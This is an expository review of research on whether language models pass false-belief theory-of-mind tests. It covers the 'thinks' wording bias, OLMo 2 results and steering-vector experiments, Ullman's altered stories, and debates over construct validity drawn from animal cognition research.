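In Trott and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-3's answers depended partly on the wording of the last sentence. It leaned towards the Start location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and towards the End location, where the book really was, after "Sean goes to get the book from the". It did this whether or not Sean had seen the book being moved. Trott and colleagues had not designed the study around this Knowledge Cue effect and gave it only a few lines, but it means that some of a model's correct answers may come from an association with a particular word rather than from tracking what the character knows.

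### What "thinks" suggests

"Think" is a non-factive verb, meaning that it does not imply the truth of what follows. "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" commits the speaker to Bo having gone, but "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" does not. Listeners may even take the second sentence as a hint that Bo didn't go, because a speaker who knew that he had would normally say "knows". If writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or mistaken beliefs, a language model can learn that association from text. In the false belief passages, the mistaken belief is always that the object is still at the Start location, so a model with this association will lean towards Start. The opposite lean after "goes to get" may have an equally simple cause, since a person can only get a book from where it actually is.

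In their 2026 study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that people have the same bias. Other things being equal, the odds of a person answering with the Start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after the action wording. Some models leaned the other way, others had a far stronger bias than people, and the bias tended to be stronger in larger models. The human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects, but people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen.

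Trott and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. The link between "thinks" and falsehood is a pattern in how people use one word, and text contains many examples of it. A reader can work out what David believes about the wine only by keeping track of who was present when it moved, which may be harder to learn from text. On this account, language statistics could explain how strongly people react to "thinks" but not how strongly they react to what a character saw. But people might instead associate "thinks" with falsehood because they wonder why the writer didn't use "knows". The models' effects also varied so widely that finding the human effect within their range is only weak evidence that language statistics explain it.

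### Where the wording helps and where it hurts

In March 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported results from 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. They also searched the training data of the OLMo 2 family, which includes the best performers in the 41-model study, and did not find the stories, which suggests that those models had not memorised the answers.

Across the 17 models, the word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had seen it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2, measured in billions of parameters. These are base models at the end of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Each percentage is based on 48 passages.

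| Size | False Belief, "goes to get" | False Belief, "thinks" | True Belief, "goes to get" | True Belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

When the passage uses "thinks", the largest model gets 98% of False Belief passages right but only 35% of those in which the character watched the move, which is worse than guessing. A researcher who tested it only on the False Belief passages might conclude that it had mastered the task.

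The 7-billion-parameter model comes close to following a fixed rule. After "goes to get", it chose the End location in 94 of 96 passages, so its perfect True Belief score is no evidence that it was tracking beliefs. The largest model chose the Start location more often after "thinks" than after "goes to get", but what the character saw also made a large difference with both wordings. After "thinks", it chose Start in 98% of passages when the character had missed the move and in 65% when the character had watched it. After "goes to get", the figures were 83% and 25%.

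Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on True and False Belief passages. Across the 17 models, larger models scored higher on False Belief passages but lower on True Belief passages, so greater size did not bring them closer to this standard. Instruction tuning made the models somewhat less sensitive to wording, while further training in step-by-step reasoning made them more sensitive to it. The standard is sensible for exposing shortcuts, but it may be too strict as a definition of theory of mind, because people also have the "thinks" bias and find True Belief passages somewhat harder.

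The researchers then tried to change a model's answers by altering its internal numbers, without changing the words of the passage. They gave the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pairs of passages that differed only in the Knowledge Cue, and compared the lists of numbers with which the model represented them. They called the difference between the two lists a "think" vector, which they could add to the model's internal numbers or subtract from them. They built the vector for each story from the other eleven, to keep details of the story from leaking into the test.

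When the researchers added the vector to passages with "goes to get", the model's answers became more like those it gave for "thinks". Its accuracy rose on False Belief passages and fell on True Belief ones. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect with both wordings. Adding it to False Belief passages that already contained "thinks" also lowered accuracy, which was the only result that did not fit the pattern. The model's accuracy was already near its maximum on those passages, and the researchers suspect that adding the vector disrupted the model.

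This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answers changed as a result. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the verb, because the vector captures every difference between "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the", including any tendency of "get" to make the model favour the object's real location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that the experiment needs repeating with other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

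### The character who moved the object

Three months later, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) took up the same problem. The paper, which shares two authors with the original study, tested copies of models that their developers had saved at successive points in training. Its scores do not match those in the table above, because the two studies used different saved copies and calculated word probabilities differently.

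Models scored above chance only if they were large and had been trained on a great deal of text. Pythia, an older family of models, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and even its 12-billion-parameter version stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models rose above chance, and they did so late in pretraining.

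Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on False Belief passages with "goes to get" rose suddenly, at about the same points as its accuracy on True Belief passages with "thinks" fell. Both changes mean that the model was choosing the Start location more often. Part of its apparent progress in tracking beliefs may therefore have been a general shift towards Start.

Rivière and colleagues also asked about the other character. In the wine story, Marta moves the wine from the garage to the fridge, so she always knows where it is. But after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model gave "garage" the higher probability. It also leaned more towards "garage" when David had missed the move, although what David knows doesn't affect what Marta believes.

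The model usually answered correctly when the researchers asked where the object was at the start and end of the story and who had moved it, so it had not simply lost track of events. It learned to answer these questions earlier in training than it learned the false belief task, as one would expect if following beliefs builds on following events. But it could not reliably identify who had first put the object away, and tended to name the character who moved it later. Simpler wording of the questions did not help. Rivière and colleagues think the model may have overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

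The errors about Marta are hard to explain if the model tracks beliefs, since it could name her as the person who moved the wine. But they come from one model, and the study has no human answers to the new questions. Some people might also hesitate over "Marta thinks", given their own bias.

### Stories with one detail changed

The question about the mover comes from an earlier dispute. In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, a close relative of the model in the San Diego study, passed standard theory of mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that researchers must either accept that such models have theory of mind or doubt the tests. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied by changing small details in Kosinski's stories.

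In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it holds chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a second story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself thought the cat was still in the basket.

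Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. A program that gets a hundred easy multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Ullman's figures also show the "thinks" bias, three years before anyone had measured it in people. He tried two endings for each altered version of the cat story, one with "thinks" and one with "will look for". The probability of the old location was higher after "thinks" in all four versions. For Mark, it was 99% after "thinks" and 54% after "will look for". Some of the failures Ullman found may therefore have come from the verb as well as from the altered detail.

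In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, including Jones and Bergen, looked for where the models' reasoning fails. They used stories about transparent containers with misleading labels. GPT-4 answered about 20% correctly, and replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to about 40%, and adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. With an equally long sentence saying that she recognizes what the label says, the score was 27%, so added length alone does not explain the improvement.

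Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match familiar patterns, but failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container knows what is in it. Their hint supplies much of the answer, since a character who recognises the contents can hardly believe the label. The researchers also note that inferring what someone knows from what they see is arguably part of theory of mind.

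Later models have overcome most of Ullman's alterations, though not all. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on newly written versions. Nearly all of them still failed when the moved-object story used transparent containers or placed the objects on the containers instead of in them. In both cases the returning character could see at once where the object was. In its reasoning about one such story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and wrongly gave the standard answer to that task.

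### What a test should measure

These results bear on construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement comes from not separating two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Favourable studies mostly address the first question and critical studies the second, so the two sets of findings can both be correct.

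Jones and Trott illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its forehead after looking in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. A story about a transparent bag tests whether the model knows what "transparent" means and can combine that knowledge with the rest of the story. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though not as badly as the models. The wording can mislead as well. If a story specifies that Sam can't smell or taste the contents of the bag, readers may assume that this matters and that Sam has to rely on the label.

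Hu and colleagues advise measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect, adding control questions for the other skills a test requires, and using models that do not change between tests. The 2023 study included human data, and the 2026 studies used open models. The factual questions that Rivière and colleagues asked are the sort of control recommended. There is much less evidence about how the models compute their answers. The experiment with the "think" vector provides some, but it concerns the effect of wording, not how a model represents what a character saw.

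### Three readings of a passing score

Trott and colleagues discussed the validity problem in their 2023 article, and set out three ways to interpret GPT-3's partial success.

They call the first view the duck test, after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. On this view, GPT-3 has a weaker form of the human ability. The argument for it is that researchers have used success on false belief tasks as evidence that infants and apes understand beliefs, so to be consistent they should accept the same evidence from a machine. The drawback is that researchers can't distinguish a mind from a good imitation by behaviour alone, and Hu and colleagues' robot would count as recognising itself. The verdict also depends on which behaviour researchers test, since a model that looks competent on the standard story may look much less so when the question is about Marta.

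Axiomatic rejection holds that language models cannot reason about minds, whatever they score, because they have no bodies, no goals of their own and no social life. If they pass, the test must be flawed. This view takes seriously how different a text predictor is from a person, and it fits older complaints that the false belief task measures the wrong things. It also directs attention to accidental cues, like those that let the horse Clever Hans appear to do arithmetic by watching his questioner. But no experiment on behaviour could change the mind of someone who holds this view, and they may also have to give up a test that psychologists have relied on for forty years.

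The remaining option is that the test is valid for people but not for models. Trott and colleagues call this differential construct validity and attribute it to Ullman. People judge minds partly by what they know about the process behind the behaviour. Ullman gives the example of a recorded voice that says "have a nice day" when a sensor detects someone passing. It isn't rude to ignore the recording, as it would be to ignore a person who said the same thing. Children learn from far less language than models do, and there is reason to think their minds work differently, so the same score need not mean the same thing for both.

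This view avoids Kosinski's dilemma, but it needs evidence about how people and models reach their answers. It also requires deciding how similar the two processes must be. A loose criterion would include almost anything that behaves correctly, and a very strict one would exclude any mind not built like a human one. Even if the processes matched, researchers would have to decide whether to call them belief attribution, because they might find that people, too, solve the task with simpler and more general processes.

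Trott and colleagues endorsed none of the three. They saw persuasive arguments for each and thought the existing evidence was not enough to choose between them.

### The same argument about apes

Researchers who study animals have had a version of this dispute for decades. Chimpanzees and other great apes sometimes behave as if they understood what another individual has seen or believes. Sceptics reply that an ape could behave this way by learning rules about visible behaviour, for example that a rival facing away will not compete for food. No single experiment can rule this out, because even an animal that understands minds has to infer what others have seen or believe from what it can observe.

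In 2015, the philosopher Marta Halina proposed addressing this problem with many experiments in which the visible cues differ but the mental state is the same. Closed eyes, a turned head and a solid barrier look different, but each prevents an individual from seeing. If an ape responds to all of them in the same way, it is probably grouping them by how they affect what the other individual knows, because a separate rule for each cue becomes less plausible as the number of cues grows.

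Trott and colleagues recommend the same strategy for language models. They would credit a model with understanding beliefs if it behaved as though it did across a wide range of experiments and materials, provided that researchers would credit people on the same evidence. EPITOME, with its six tasks, was a step in this direction. Ullman's alterations work similarly, because a transparent bag, a friend's honest report and having packed the bag herself are all ways for Sam to know what is inside. GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" for all three when asked what Sam believed, but when asked what she loved eating, it switched to "popcorn" only for the transparent bag.
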